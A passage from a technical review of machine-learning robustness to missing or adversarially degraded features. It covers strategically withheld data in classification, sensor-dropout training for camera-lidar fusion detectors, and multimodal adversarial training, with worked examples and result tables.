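With both copies gone, the SVM's accuracy was close to chance, because it had put nearly all its weight on them. The robust classifier came within about two points of the best possible error. It made no errors with one copy missing, and restoring a feature that always equals the label cannot cause a mistake unless its weight is negative. It therefore almost certainly made no errors with both copies present, which means that robustness did not reduce clean accuracy here.

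To see why, consider a smaller case with two features that each read +1 or −1. The first always matches the label and has a weight of 2, while the second matches it 80% of the time and has a weight of 1. When both features work, the first determines the prediction because its weight is larger, so the classifier is always right. When the first is missing, the prediction depends on the second alone and is right 80% of the time. No other rule does better in either situation.

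Rostamizadeh, Agarwal and Bartlett (2011), in *Learning with Missing Features*, use nearly the same pair of features to argue that no fixed weights perform well both with and without the better one. But they measure squared loss, which penalises a total for being too large as well as for having the wrong sign. Under squared loss, the best weights are 1 on the first feature and 0 on the second when the first works, and 0.6 on the second when it doesn't. If a classifier is judged only on its errors, the same weights can do well in both cases. The three-sensor example did have a conflict between the two cases, because the second sensor was useful only for cancelling noise in the first.

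Where there is a conflict, Rostamizadeh and colleagues let the weights depend on the mask. They prove that learning separate, unrestricted weights for each mask can require a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features. They therefore also study a restricted version, in which the presence or absence of each sensor raises or lowers the weights on the others by a fixed amount. With 8 sensors, the restricted version uses 64 numbers, compared with 2,048 for separate weights for all 256 masks. It can still respond sensibly to a failure, for example by shifting a failed sensor's weight to its neighbours.

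### Spam and digits under a greedy attacker

For the main tests, Dekel and colleagues built an attacker that ranks the features of each test input by how much they support the right answer per unit of value, y w_j x_j / v_j. In that order, it deletes every feature that supports the right answer and fits the remaining budget. This finds the worst mask when all values are 1, but may not when they are unequal. Suppose the budget is 10, one feature has a value of 6 and contributes 6, and two others each have a value of 5 and contribute 4.5. The attacker deletes the first feature, which leaves too little budget for either of the others, and does 6 units of damage. Deleting the other two would have done 9. The measured errors can therefore be slightly too low, but the damage the attacker misses is always less than the contribution of a single feature.

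The 2008 paper used SpamBase and the MNIST digits 4 and 7, with ten-fold cross-validation. Both robust methods made fewer errors than the SVM under attack. The linear program matched or beat the Perceptron version, even though it was trained on separate chunks of the data and the weights were averaged to save computation.

The longer version added breast-cancer diagnosis and a second digit dataset, and tested all 45 pairs of digits in both digit datasets. With features deleted, the robust methods beat the SVM on every dataset. They did no better than FDROP on spam and breast cancer, but clearly better on the digits. The longer version also tested replacing the attacked features with random noise of the same mean and variance, which resembles some kinds of jamming more closely than setting them to zero does. The robust methods still beat the SVM except on the breast-cancer data, where all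 the methods performed about equally.

Dekel and colleagues attribute their advantage over FDROP on the digits to redundancy, since neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. How they valued the pixels may also be part of the explanation. They set each pixel's value by how much information it carries about the label, and removing a pixel used up that much of the attacker's limit. FDROP trains for an attacker whose limit counts every pixel equally. On SpamBase, where most features had about equal value, the methods performed alike.

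When every MNIST pixel cost the attacker the same, an attacker with even a small budget could "completely devastate" the robust classifiers as well as the SVM and FDROP. The robustness that the paper reports on MNIST therefore holds only when informative pixels cost the attacker more.

### Clean accuracy in these tests

Both papers plot error against N, starting from N = 0, but like Globerson and Roweis they tune a new classifier for each point on the curve. At N = 0, where the attacker can delete nothing of value, the robust program is hinge-loss training with capped weights, so the difference between its error and the SVM's there measures the effect of the cap. At larger N, the rise in error combines the damage done by the attack with any accuracy lost by training the classifier to withstand it.

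The curves do put an upper bound on that loss. This attacker deletes only features that support the right answer, so an attack never corrects a mistake, and a classifier's error on clean inputs cannot exceed its error under attack. As an invented example, suppose an SVM makes 5% errors on clean inputs and 45% under attack, while a robust classifier makes 15% under attack. The robust classifier then loses at most 10 points of clean accuracy and gains 30 under attack, so the break-even attack rate is at most 25% and could be close to zero. Neither paper tabulates its errors, and testing each classifier once more with nothing deleted would have measured the loss directly.

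A later test of capped weights did measure the same classifier on both clean inputs and heavily attacked ones. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) adds upper and lower limits on the weights to Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps based on a linear SVM. With both detectors set to a 1% false alarm rate on harmless apps, the capped version caught only slightly fewer unmodified malicious apps. Against an attacker who knew the weights, Drebin's detection rate fell to 60% after two changed features, while the capped version took fifteen changes to fall that far. The attacker could add features as well as remove some, so the result does not carry over directly to disabled sensors. The detector could also spread its weight over 10,000 features, far more than the number of separate sensors on a car.

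## People who withhold data to get a better decision

Globerson, Roweis, Dekel and their co-authors assumed an attacker who wants the classifier to be wrong. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, by Krishnaswamy, Li and three co-authors, looks at people who want a favourable decision about themselves, whether or not it is correct. Many US colleges require a score from at least one admission test, the SAT or the ACT. An applicant who took both and did badly on one can report only the other. The college sees that a score is missing but cannot tell whether the applicant hid it or never took the test.

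Like a sensor-disabling attacker, these applicants can remove values but not forge them. No attack budget limits how many values they can withhold, and each applicant decides what to hide after seeing their own values. The paper assumes they know the classifier. Hidden values are hard to distinguish from values missing for ordinary reasons. If every past applicant had reported both scores, the college could reject anyone with a missing score, and nobody would gain by hiding one.

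### When hiding a score pays

Suppose 100 applicants are divided among the eight profiles below. The profiles and the two rules come from the paper, but the numbers of applicants are illustrative.

| SAT | ACT | Qualified | Unqualified | Standard rule | Robust rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | 18 | 2 | Accept | Accept |
| High | Low | 9 | 3 | Accept | Accept |
| Low | High | 4 | 12 | Reject | Reject |
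| Low | Low | 1 | 15 | Reject | Reject |
| High | None | 9 | 3 | Accept | Accept |
| None | High | 8 | 4 | Accept | Reject |
| Low | None | 1 | 5 | Reject | Reject |
| None | Low | 1 | 5 | Reject | Reject |

The standard rule accepts a profile if most of the applicants who have it are qualified. When everyone reports honestly, the rule is right about 81 of the 100 applicants. But the 16 applicants with a low SAT and a high ACT can get accepted instead of rejected by hiding the SAT. Twelve of them are unqualified, so accuracy falls to 73% if all 16 hide it.

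To remove the incentive to hide a low SAT score, the college must either accept both applicants with a low SAT and high ACT and those with a high ACT alone, or reject those with a high ACT alone. The robust rule rejects them and is right about 77 applicants, whether or not anyone hides a score. It loses four points of accuracy if everyone is honest and gains four if everyone who could benefit from hiding a score does so. It is therefore more accurate overall only if more than half of those applicants would hide one. The rule wrongly rejects the eight qualified applicants who took only the ACT.

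Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier truthful if withholding never helps. Write f(x) = 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and let x′ be any version of x with some values removed. The condition is

$$f(x)\ge f(x')\quad\text{for every } x \text{ and every such } x'$$

A truthful classifier therefore accepts an applicant with a missing value only if it would accept that applicant with any value that could have been there. If all applicants are strategic, the college loses nothing by considering only truthful classifiers. It can modify any other classifier to accept everyone who would have got in by withholding data, which gives the same decisions without anyone having to withhold.

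This argument, known as the revelation principle, requires that there be no limit on withholding. Someone who can hide one value and then another must also be able to hide both. An attack budget of one sensor violates this requirement, so the principle can fail.

### Three training methods

MINCUT searches for the set of accepted profiles that produces the fewest mistakes, subject to the condition above. Accepting a profile adds one mistake for each unqualified applicant who has it, and rejecting it adds one for each qualified applicant. For the two problem profiles in the example, rejecting both produces 12 mistakes, accepting both produces 16, and accepting only the one with two scores produces 20. Accepting only the other produces 8, but it rewards applicants for hiding a score.

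With many profiles, a computer can solve this as a standard minimum-cut problem on a network. Each profile is a node. The link from a source to the node has a capacity equal to the profile's share of unqualified applicants, and the link from the node to a sink has a capacity equal to its share of qualified ones. A link of infinite capacity runs from each profile to every profile that withholding can turn it into. The minimum cut separates the source from the sink by cutting links with the smallest total capacity, which leaves the rejected profiles on the source's side and the accepted ones on the sink's side. That total equals the error rate, and the infinite links rule out any division that rewards withholding.

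MINCUT is optimal if the developer knows exactly how common each profile is. If the training sample is limited and values are measured finely, a new applicant will usually match nobody in the training data, and MINCUT rejects such applicants by default. Sorting values into a few bins reduces this problem.

Hill-climbing builds a simpler classifier. The paper proves that every truthful classifier is equivalent to a panel of smaller ones, each of which uses a fixed set of features and rejects anyone missing one of them. The panel accepts an applicant if any member does. Withholding a value can only make some members reject the applicant, so it never helps. The robust rule in the example is a panel with one member, which uses only the SAT score.

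Training refits the members one at a time, each to the training applicants whom all the other members reject, because those are the only applicants whose outcome depends on its decision. Training error never rises, and the process usually settles within five passes. The number of possible members doubles with each added feature, so the experiments used either four features or 60 selected small members.

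The third method, IC-LR (incentive-compatible logistic regression), can use all the features. Like ordinary logistic regression, it adds up weighted features, but it rescales them so that none is negative, counts a missing value as zero, and resets any negative weight to zero after each training step. Hiding a value then removes a term that was zero or positive, which cannot raise the sum. (The paper's pseudocode applies the same reset to the constant term, which would make the classifier accept everyone. The text restricts only the feature weights.)

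The drawback is that IC-LR ignores any feature that counts against the applicant, such as a record of late payments. To use such a feature, developers can add a reversed copy of it, or split it into bins and give each bin its own weight.

### Results on credit data

Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested the methods on credit-approval data from Australia (690 cases and 15 features), Germany (1,000 and 20), Poland (5,910 and 64) and Taiwan (30,000 and 23). For the main results they balanced the two classes, so guessing is right about 50% of the time. In the unbalanced Polish data, accepting everyone is right about 93% of the time, so a classifier that anyone can fool can still score high accuracy. To imitate values missing for ordinary reasons, they deleted between 0 and 50% of all values at random, in steps of 10 percentage points, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

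They scored each method once with honest applicants and once with applicants who withheld data whenever doing so would get them accepted. With four features there are at most 16 combinations to withhold, so the test can try them all and use the most harmful attack available to these applicants. The tests of FDROP used random deletions instead.

The table gives accuracy in percent with four features and 20% of values missing. The truthful methods have one figure each because withholding data doesn't change their accuracy. For the two standard methods, the first figure is for honest applicants and the second is for strategic ones.

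| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hill-climbing | 79.2 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 64.8 |
| MINCUT | 77.0 | 58.0 | 50.1 | 65.2 |
| MINCUT with bins | 78.9 | 62.9 | 69.2 | 64.9 |
| IC-LR | 78.8 | 65.4 | 63.9 | 49.9 |
| IC-LR with bins | 80.0 | 65.1 | 69.8 | 64.6 |
| Gaps filled with averages | 79.6 / 79.1 | 66.3 / 58.0 | 71.4 / 66.0 | 67.0 / 61.8 |
| One model per pattern of gaps | 80.8 / 54.5 | 63.1 / 50.8 | 67.0 / 51.1 | 66.5 / 59.0 |

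Withholding data does the most damage to the mask-aware classifier in the last row. It uses a separate logistic regression for each pattern of missing data, so an applicant can choose what to withhold to get the most lenient one. In the three-sensor example, knowing the mask gave robustness without reducing accuracy on normal inputs, but the rule for each mask already took the attacker into account.

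Filling gaps with the average works much better, partly by luck. When the average value happens to count against an applicant, hiding the true value rarely helps them. On the Polish data, hill-climbing is 5.5 points less accurate than this standard method when applicants are honest, and no more accurate when they withhold data strategically.

Robustness is a better tradeoff when the classifier uses every feature. The next table compares IC-LR with logistic regression that fills in missing values with averages. Both use binned features, and 20% of values are again missing. The last column gives the break-even attack rate, which here is the share of applicants who would have to be strategic for the two methods to be equally accurate.

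| Data | IC-LR | Standard, honest | Standard, strategic | Given up | Gained | Break-even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | 80.5 | 80.9 | 72.3 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 5% |
| Germany | 65.3 | 65.9 | 55.4 | 0.6 | 9.9 | 6% |
| Poland | 77.3 | 78.3 | 50.3 | 1.0 | 27.0 | 4% |
| Taiwan | 66.7 | 69.7 | 50.1 | 3.0 | 16.6 | 15% |

More features let applicants hide more, and the standard method does no better than guessing on the Polish and Taiwanese data. The extra features also give IC-LR more evidence. These break-even rates are low enough for a lender to take seriously, since withholding data is free and any applicant can do it.

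The figures for honest applicants don't measure clean accuracy, because a fifth of the values are missing. With nothing missing, IC-LR's accuracy on the four datasets was 85.7%, 69.0%, 81.7% and 70.5%, compared with 85.6%, 68.8%, 81.4% and 70.5% for the standard method. Robustness therefore did not reduce accuracy on complete data, and there is a simple reason for this when scores are grouped into bins. If an ordinary classifier gives a low score a weight of −1 and a high score a weight of +1, changing these to 0 and 2 and lowering the constant term by 1 removes the negative weight and leaves every decision on complete data unchanged. The change affects only applicants with missing scores, because a missing score now counts the same as a low one.

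The cost therefore comes from ordinary gaps, and it grows with them. On the Taiwanese data it rose from nothing with complete data to 4.7 points with half the values missing, and on the Polish data to 2.0 points. (Each figure comes from classifiers trained and tested at the same rate of missing values. The paper does not test a classifier trained on data with gaps on complete inputs.)

### From applicants to saboteurs

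Some of this applies directly to disabled sensors. An attacker who cuts a cable can also make the loss look like an ordinary fault. When ordinary faults are rarer, a system can more safely treat a missing reading as a sign of attack. It is also realistic to assume that the training data contain ordinary gaps but no strategic ones, because a developer is likely to have records of sensor failures long before anyone attacks the system.

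The methods also don't depend on keeping the classifier secret. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) questions whether an organisation would choose to disclose its whole classifier, as much of this research assumes. With a truthful classifier it wouldn't have to, because applicants need to know only that withholding never helps. Secrecy may not help, though. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) finds that the guaranteed limit on the decision-maker's mistakes can become much higher when people can't see the current classifier and change their features in response to past ones.

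The main difference is the attacker's goal. Suppose a saboteur can delete one score from any applicant who has two, and wants to cause as many wrong decisions as possible. Under the robust rule in the example, deleting the SAT score gets 27 more qualified applicants rejected, and accuracy falls from 77% to 50%. The standard rule's accuracy falls from 81% to 60%, so it does better against this attacker. It accepts applicants who have only a high ACT score, so qualified applicants with two high scores are still accepted whichever one they lose. A rule that treats every missing score as a bad sign stops applicants from hiding low scores, but it also lets a saboteur get qualified applicants rejected by deleting high ones.

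The one-way assumption also makes the computation easier. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, give an efficient algorithm for a more general version of the problem when everyone prefers the same outcomes, and prove that the problem becomes computationally hard once preferences differ even slightly.

Some people who disable sensors want to push the decision in only one direction. A burglar, for example, wants the alarm system to report that all is well. If "all clear" is the favourable decision and the developer trains the system with IC-LR, each working sensor can add evidence that all is well and a disabled one adds none, so the burglar gains nothing by cutting cables. However, the system raises more false alarms when a sensor fails by itself, and anyone who wants false alarms can cause them by cutting cables.

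Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, argue that training against an opponent who wants to cause any error is needlessly conservative when the defender knows something about the opponent's goals. Their method trains against every goal the defender considers possible, and becomes ordinary adversarial training if the defender can rule none out. In their experiments, even mild knowledge of the opponent's goals could improve accuracy, though the gain depended on the task. For the alarm, the developer would have to decide whether to prepare only for burglars or also for someone who sets it off repeatedly so that the guards stop responding.

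## Camera and lidar fusion with one degraded sensor

The experiments described so far mostly used linear models, and the missing inputs were words, pixels or test scores. A self-driving car has a few large sensors, and a deep neural network usually combines them. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, trained such a network to cope with a fault in the sensor where a fault would reduce its performance most.

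Kim and Ghosh added noise to a sensor's data or removed part of it, but never switched a sensor off, so their work is not a direct test of sensor-disabling attacks. Their networks were also object detectors, which have to find cars and draw boxes around them, so the scores aren't the share of inputs the networks get right. The results are still useful because they include scores for the same trained networks on both clean and degraded data, which the early experiments on deleted features lacked.

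### Shared and sensor-specific information

Kim and Ghosh start with a linear model that predicts a number y from two sensors. A camera and a lidar can both register that there is an object ahead, but only the camera sees its colour and only the lidar measures its distance directly. Let z₁ be the information that only sensor 1 provides, z₂ the information that only sensor 2 provides, and z₃ the information that both provide. The number to predict is

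$$y=\beta_1z_1+\beta_2z_2+\beta_3z_3$$

In the paper these are vectors, but single numbers are enough to show the idea. The model can take z₃ from either sensor. If it gives z₃ a weight of g₁ through sensor 1 and g₂ through sensor 2, it makes no errors on clean data as long as g₁ + g₂ = β₃. Infinitely many models satisfy this condition, and they all give the same outputs on clean data.

Noise on one sensor distinguishes them. If each component of that sensor's reading has independent noise with variance σ², the expected squared error is σ²(β₁² + g₁²) when the noise is on sensor 1 and σ²(β₂² + g₂²) when it is on sensor 2. Suppose β₁ = 1, β₂ = 2, β₃ = 3 and σ² = 1.

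| Weight on shared information (g₁, g₂) | Error, noise on sensor 1 | Error, noise on sensor 2 | Larger error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 3) | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| (3, 0) | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The best split takes more of the shared information from sensor 1, because noise on sensor 2 already does more damage through z₂. If z₂ mattered much more than everything else, the best model would take all the shared information from sensor 1. The standard approach of adding noise to both sensors at once would produce the even split in the third row, because it minimises the sum of the two errors instead of the larger one.

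All four models have perfect accuracy on clean data, so robustness does not reduce clean accuracy here. Unlike in the three-sensor example at the start, no sensor here is used to cancel another's noise.

If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, disabling sensor 1 by setting it to zero causes an expected squared error of β₁² + g₁², just as noise did. The split (2, 1) is therefore still the best among models that make no errors on clean data, with a worst-case error of 5. A mask-aware model could reduce that to 4 by taking z₃ entirely from the working sensor. A fixed model can also reach 4, but only by counting some of the shared information twice when both sensors work, which causes a squared error of at least 1.6 on clean data. Kim and Ghosh exclude such fixed models by requiring perfect predictions on clean data.

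### The maximum single-source loss

For a network f with n sensors, Kim and Ghosh define the loss on an example as

$$L_{\max}=\max_{i}\;L\big(y,\;f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\varepsilon_i,\dots,x_n)\big)$$

where ε_i is the noise added to sensor i. The maximum is over the choice of sensor only. The noise itself is random, so this corresponds to an attacker who can pick the sensor but cannot design the interference. If a blank reading replaced the noisy one, the formula would describe worst-case training with an attack budget of one sensor.

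Kim and Ghosh alternate between corrupted and clean batches of training data, because nobody knows which parameters in a deep network carry the shared information, and so the developer can't hold clean performance fixed and adjust only the rest. On one step, the program computes the loss with noise on the camera, computes it again with noise on the lidar, and adjusts the network to reduce the larger of the two. On the next step, it trains on clean data. Finding the larger loss takes one forward pass per sensor, but the program does the longer calculation of how to change the parameters only once.

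They tested this against two simpler methods that also use clean data on every second step. One skips the comparison and corrupts the sensors in turn. The other corrupts both sensors at once.

### Results with noisy sensors

Kim and Ghosh used the detector AVOD, which combines camera images with a bird's-eye view of the lidar points. In the main version, it averages the features it extracts from each. They used the KITTI driving dataset, with 3,712 frames for training and 3,769 for validation, and looked only at cars, which KITTI divides into easy, moderate and hard cases.

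The detector's score is its average precision (AP). Precision is the share of reported cars that are real, and AP averages it over a range of thresholds, from strict ones that report only the most certain detections to loose ones that find more of the cars. Worst-sensor AP is the lower of two AP scores, one measured with noise on the camera and the other with noise on the lidar. This measure fits an attacker who chooses one sensor and attacks it for the whole journey.

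The noise was much harsher on the camera than on the lidar. The camera noise had a standard deviation of about 191 on a 0 to 255 pixel scale, which must obscure most of the picture, while each lidar coordinate moved by around 15 centimetres. The table gives the AP for 3D boxes.

| Training | Clean: easy | Clean: moderate | Clean: hard | Worst sensor: easy | Worst sensor: moderate | Worst sensor: hard |
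| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 76.41 | 72.74 | 66.86 | 47.41 | 41.84 | 36.47 |
| Noise on both sensors | 75.96 | 66.68 | 65.97 | 61.53 | 52.72 | 47.25 |
| Alternating sensors | 77.46 | 67.61 | 66.06 | 71.66 | 57.61 | 55.90 |
| Maximum loss | 76.28 | 67.10 | 66.51 | 71.65 | 62.14 | 56.78 |

On easy cases, training on the maximum loss raised worst-sensor AP by 24.24 points and lowered clean AP by 0.13. If we treat AP as a stand-in for accuracy, the break-even attack rate is about 0.5%. On hard cases it is about 1.7%. On moderate cases, however, the detector lost 5.64 points of clean AP and gained 20.30, which gives a break-even rate of about 22%. (These rates are rough, because AP on a mixture of clean and attacked frames is not exactly the weighted average of the two scores.)

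Kim and Ghosh describe this result as "preserving the original performance on clean data", apart from a small decrease in the moderate bird's-eye-view score. That score fell from 86.49 to 79.60, and the moderate 3D score fell by nearly as much, so the description fits only the easy and hard cases. They do acknowledge in a footnote that robustness comes with "minor degradation".

Oddly, the loss is much larger on moderate cases than on easier or harder ones. The published intervals come from repeating the noisy evaluations five times, and the clean scores have no intervals. A second training run might have given a noticeably larger or smaller loss.

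Kim and Ghosh avoided most of the loss with a variant that started from the standard detector and retrained only the layers that combine the sensors and make predictions, leaving feature extraction unchanged. With alternating sensors, this kept moderate clean AP at 71.99 and raised worst-sensor AP to 56.20. The same method trained from scratch reached a worst-sensor AP of 57.61, but its break-even rate is about 25%, compared with about 5% for the retrained version. They conclude that training from scratch works better overall, and it does give higher scores under noise. A developer who expects few attacks would probably prefer the retrained version.

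### Whether the maximum was necessary

Training on the maximum loss and simple alternation scored almost the same on easy cases, at 71.65 and 71.66. On moderate cases, the maximum loss scored 62.14, about 4.5 points higher than alternation's 57.61. In the bird's-eye view, alternation did slightly better on moderate cases, with a worst-sensor AP of 79.56 against 78.90, and it lost no clean AP.

Kim and Ghosh suggest that alternating which sensor is corrupted may be enough when there are only two. Each sensor then gets half of the corrupted training steps, so the more harmful fault is never rare in training. With 20 sensors, the same method would spend only 5% of those steps on the sensor whose fault is most harmful. The paper's experiments use no more than two sensors.

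The results also depended on how the network combined its sensors. When AVOD concatenated the two sets of features instead of averaging them, the model with standard training was much more fragile, with a worst-sensor AP of 31.23 on easy cases. Retraining with alternation raised that to 44.25, the maximum loss raised it to 64.39, and noise on both sensors at once raised it to 68.21. On moderate cases the maximum loss was slightly ahead of noise on both sensors (55.12 against 54.50), but it lowered clean AP by 8 points.

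Kim and Ghosh also designed a latent ensemble layer, which learns which features from each sensor to mix and uses a penalty to keep the mixtures small. Without robust training, it raised worst-sensor AP from 47.41 to 61.97 on easy cases and from 41.84 to 53.95 on moderate ones. Clean AP rose by 1.4 points on easy cases and fell by 5 on moderate ones.

Robust training was less worthwhile on top of this layer. The maximum loss raised scores by 6.19 points under noise on easy cases and lowered them by 3.54 on clean data, so it breaks even when about 36% of inputs are noisy. Training with noise on both sensors worked better with this layer, scoring higher on clean data (75.00 against 74.25) and with the worst sensor degraded (74.24 against 68.16). The linear theory predicts that the maximum loss always does at least as well, so its ranking doesn't carry over reliably to deep networks.

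### Results with thinned-out data

The second kind of degradation is closer to disabling a sensor. Kim and Ghosh kept only 16 of the lidar's 64 laser lines, or blacked out three of every four rows of the camera image. They tested this degradation only with their own fusion layer.

| Training | Clean: easy | Clean: moderate | Clean: hard | Worst sensor: easy | Worst sensor: moderate | Worst sensor: hard |
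| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 77.79 | 67.69 | 66.31 | 61.70 | 51.66 | 46.17 |
| Alternating sensors | 76.22 | 66.05 | 63.87 | 64.77 | 53.34 | 48.29 |
| Maximum loss | 75.54 | 66.26 | 63.72 | 73.33 | 57.85 | 54.91 |

The maximum loss was clearly worth the extra computation. It gained 11.6 points on easy cases, while alternation gained 3.1 with nearly the same drop in clean AP. The break-even rates for the maximum loss are about 16% on easy cases, 19% on moderate and 23% on hard.

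The detector still received a quarter of the data, in a regular pattern that it was trained on. A jammed or unplugged lidar delivers either nothing or unfamiliar data, so these scores don't show how the detector would perform with one sensor off.

### When the attacker designs the interference

Instead of random noise, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) used an attacker who knows the network and searches for the small change to the camera image or the lidar points that does the most harm (*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*). Most of their detectors were versions of YOLOv4, a standard network that draws 2D boxes on an image. One version merged the camera and lidar data at the input (early fusion), and another processed them separately before merging them (late fusion).

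During training, the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 2 and move each lidar point by at most 0.3 metres. The attacker could alter either the whole input or only the parts inside the boxes around cars. The second attack is closer to what a person could do on a road, such as putting stickers on a car.

On Waymo's self-driving data, early fusion had an mAP (average precision averaged over cars, pedestrians and cyclists) of 0.361 on clean inputs. Adversarial training on whole-image attacks reduced that to 0.200. It also made early fusion less robust to the attack it had trained on, except when the attack was so strong that every model did badly. Wang and colleagues call this overfitting to the attacker. In one of their illustrations, the late-fusion detector draws a box so large that it is certain to contain the car but gives little information about where the car is.

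Training on camera attacks also made the detector much more vulnerable to lidar attacks. Training on lidar attacks usually made it more vulnerable to camera attacks, but less severely.

One possible reason comes from Kim and Ghosh's linear model. If a developer trains only against noise on sensor 1, the best model takes all the shared information from sensor 2, so the error from noise on sensor 1 falls from 5 to 1 and the error from noise on sensor 2 rises from 5 to 13. In the real detectors, part of the effect is simply that a network whose clean score has fallen to 0.200 is likely to score poorly under any attack, even if the attack does no more damage than before.

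Training against attacks on both sensors at once may not give the best protection against an attack on one. With the weights used above, every way of splitting the shared information between the sensors is equally good against an attack on both, so joint training does not favor the balanced split. An attack on one sensor can do up to 5 units of damage to some of these models but only 3 to the balanced one. Kim and Ghosh had argued in an appendix that, for a linear classifier, joint training should also protect against single-sensor attacks if neither sensor's own information is too dominant, but their argument does not cover this case.

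Joint training helped only a little in the experiments. Early fusion became somewhat more robust than the original model to attacks on the whole image or the whole lidar scan, while late fusion remained worse than the original against camera attacks. When the attacker could move only the lidar points on cars, every jointly trained fusion model did worse than the same model without joint training. Of the joint methods, training on attacks inside the car boxes almost always gave the best results, even against attacks on the whole input.

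The scores on clean KITTI data show how much each kind of training reduced accuracy. AVOD's scores are for cars only, so they are not comparable with the others.

| Trained against attacks on | Early fusion | Late fusion | AVOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.744 |
| Whole image | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.685 |
| Image, cars only | 0.441 | 0.422 | 0.709 |
| Whole lidar scan | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.653 |
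| Lidar, cars only | 0.412 | 0.417 | 0.699 |
| Both, whole input | 0.424 | 0.405 | 0.672 |
| Both, cars only | 0.446 | 0.428 | 0.713 |

Every defence reduced clean mAP by between 4% and 17% of its original value. Wang and colleagues report the attacked scores only as curves, so the gains under attack cannot be compared exactly with these losses. Where training lowered both the clean and the attacked score, it would not be worth using at any attack rate.

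Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) had better results in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*. They placed a specially shaped and coloured object on a vehicle to hide the vehicle from detectors that use both lidar and images. Combining adversarial training with removing noise from the network's internal features made the detectors significantly more robust. Wang and colleagues point out that such attacks are highly visible, which may make them easier to learn.

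*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI systems that act in the physical world, still cites the harm from training on one sensor and lists training on several sensors as the countermeasure. The experiments only modestly support that countermeasure.

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) describes a different approach, closer to a mask-aware classifier. An extra network compares the modalities to find one that is inconsistent with the others, and its output shifts weight to a fusion method suited to that fault. The classifier therefore has to infer which input is unreliable. This is harder with only two sensors, because a disagreement between camera and lidar does not show which is wrong.

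### Training according to each modality's vulnerability

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, study classifiers in the strict sense. Joint training usually treats every modality as equally vulnerable, a weakness that their method, VARMAT, addresses. They tested it on recognising sentiment (the CMU-MOSEI dataset) and humour (UR-FUNNY) from video, text and audio, and digits from images and audio (AVMNIST).

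The attacker changes the features that the network receives from each modality, not the raw recordings. For a small attack of strength λ, the increase in the loss is approximately

$$\Delta L\approx\lambda\sum_m w_m\,\|\nabla_{x_m}L\|\,\|x_m\|$$

where x_m stands for the features of modality m, the gradient ∇L measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in them, and w_m is the share of the attack that goes to that modality. A modality is therefore vulnerable if its features are large or the loss is sensitive to them. VARMAT adds the sum of the gradient sizes to the training loss as a penalty, so the network has most to gain by becoming less sensitive where it is most exposed.

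Zhang and colleagues left the size of the features out of the penalty because a network could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the features. When they included it, accuracy on CMU-MOSEI was high under the attack on features, at 72.8% to 75.8%, but only 2.8% to 29.5% under attacks on the inputs, lower than VARMAT's in every case. Defences that do well only against the attack used to develop them are a common problem in this field.

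They combined VARMAT with four existing methods of fast adversarial training. For each dataset, the table shows the combination with the largest reported improvement. The attack takes ten steps at strength 0.5, and an answer counts as correct under attack only if the classifier was also right on the clean input.

| Dataset | No defence: clean / attacked | Standard adversarial training | With VARMAT |
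| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMU-MOSEI | 77.92 / 0.00 | 78.83 / 55.76 | 79.15 / 68.49 |
| UR-FUNNY | 64.56 / 5.20 | 62.48 / 41.21 | 63.89 / 59.55 |
| AVMNIST | 69.04 / 0.12 | 67.72 / 0.35 | 62.16 / 11.08 |

Compared with no defence, VARMAT lost no accuracy on clean inputs from CMU-MOSEI. On UR-FUNNY, its break-even attack rate, the share of inputs that must be attacked before the defence improves overall accuracy, is about 1.2%. On AVMNIST, it lost 6.9 points on clean inputs and gained 11 under attack, so the break-even rate is about 39%. Even with that gain, its accuracy under attack was about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

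Zhang and colleagues' test on CMU-MOSEI also supports the earlier finding about training on a single sensor. When they attacked only video, the most vulnerable modality, during training, three of the four methods were less accurate under attack than with standard adversarial training.

None of these tests disabled a modality. Setting all of a modality's features to zero changes them by their full magnitude, and the strongest attack here could change them by at most half that. However, the attacker could choose the most harmful direction for the change, so a smaller change may do more damage than deletion. Good results against these attacks therefore don't guarantee good results when a modality is deleted, or the reverse.

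### Recent tests of lost and degraded sensors

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, measured how existing models perform with degraded sensors, without training any defence. They tested two object detectors, CRN and RADIANT, and three distance-estimation models on nuScenes, a driving dataset with camera, radar and lidar recordings.

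| Attack | CRN, clean / attacked mAP | RADIANT, clean / attacked mAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest Gaussian blur on the front camera | 0.473 / 0.353 | 0.363 / 0.272 |
| 70% of radar points removed | 0.575 / 0.559 | 0.380 / 0.370 |

The clean scores differ between the camera and radar tests, so only the drops within each row are meaningful. Blurring the camera images lowered each detector's score by about a quarter, while removing most of the radar points lowered it by about 3%. The distance models showed the same imbalance. Strong blur raised one model's average error from 2.04 to 10.53, while removing 70% of the radar points raised it to 2.09.

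Zhou and colleagues explain that these detectors rely mainly on the camera. The detectors typically find objects in the image first, then keep only the radar points that match. They therefore resist radar attacks partly because they make little use of the radar, and an attacker who knew this would attack the camera instead.

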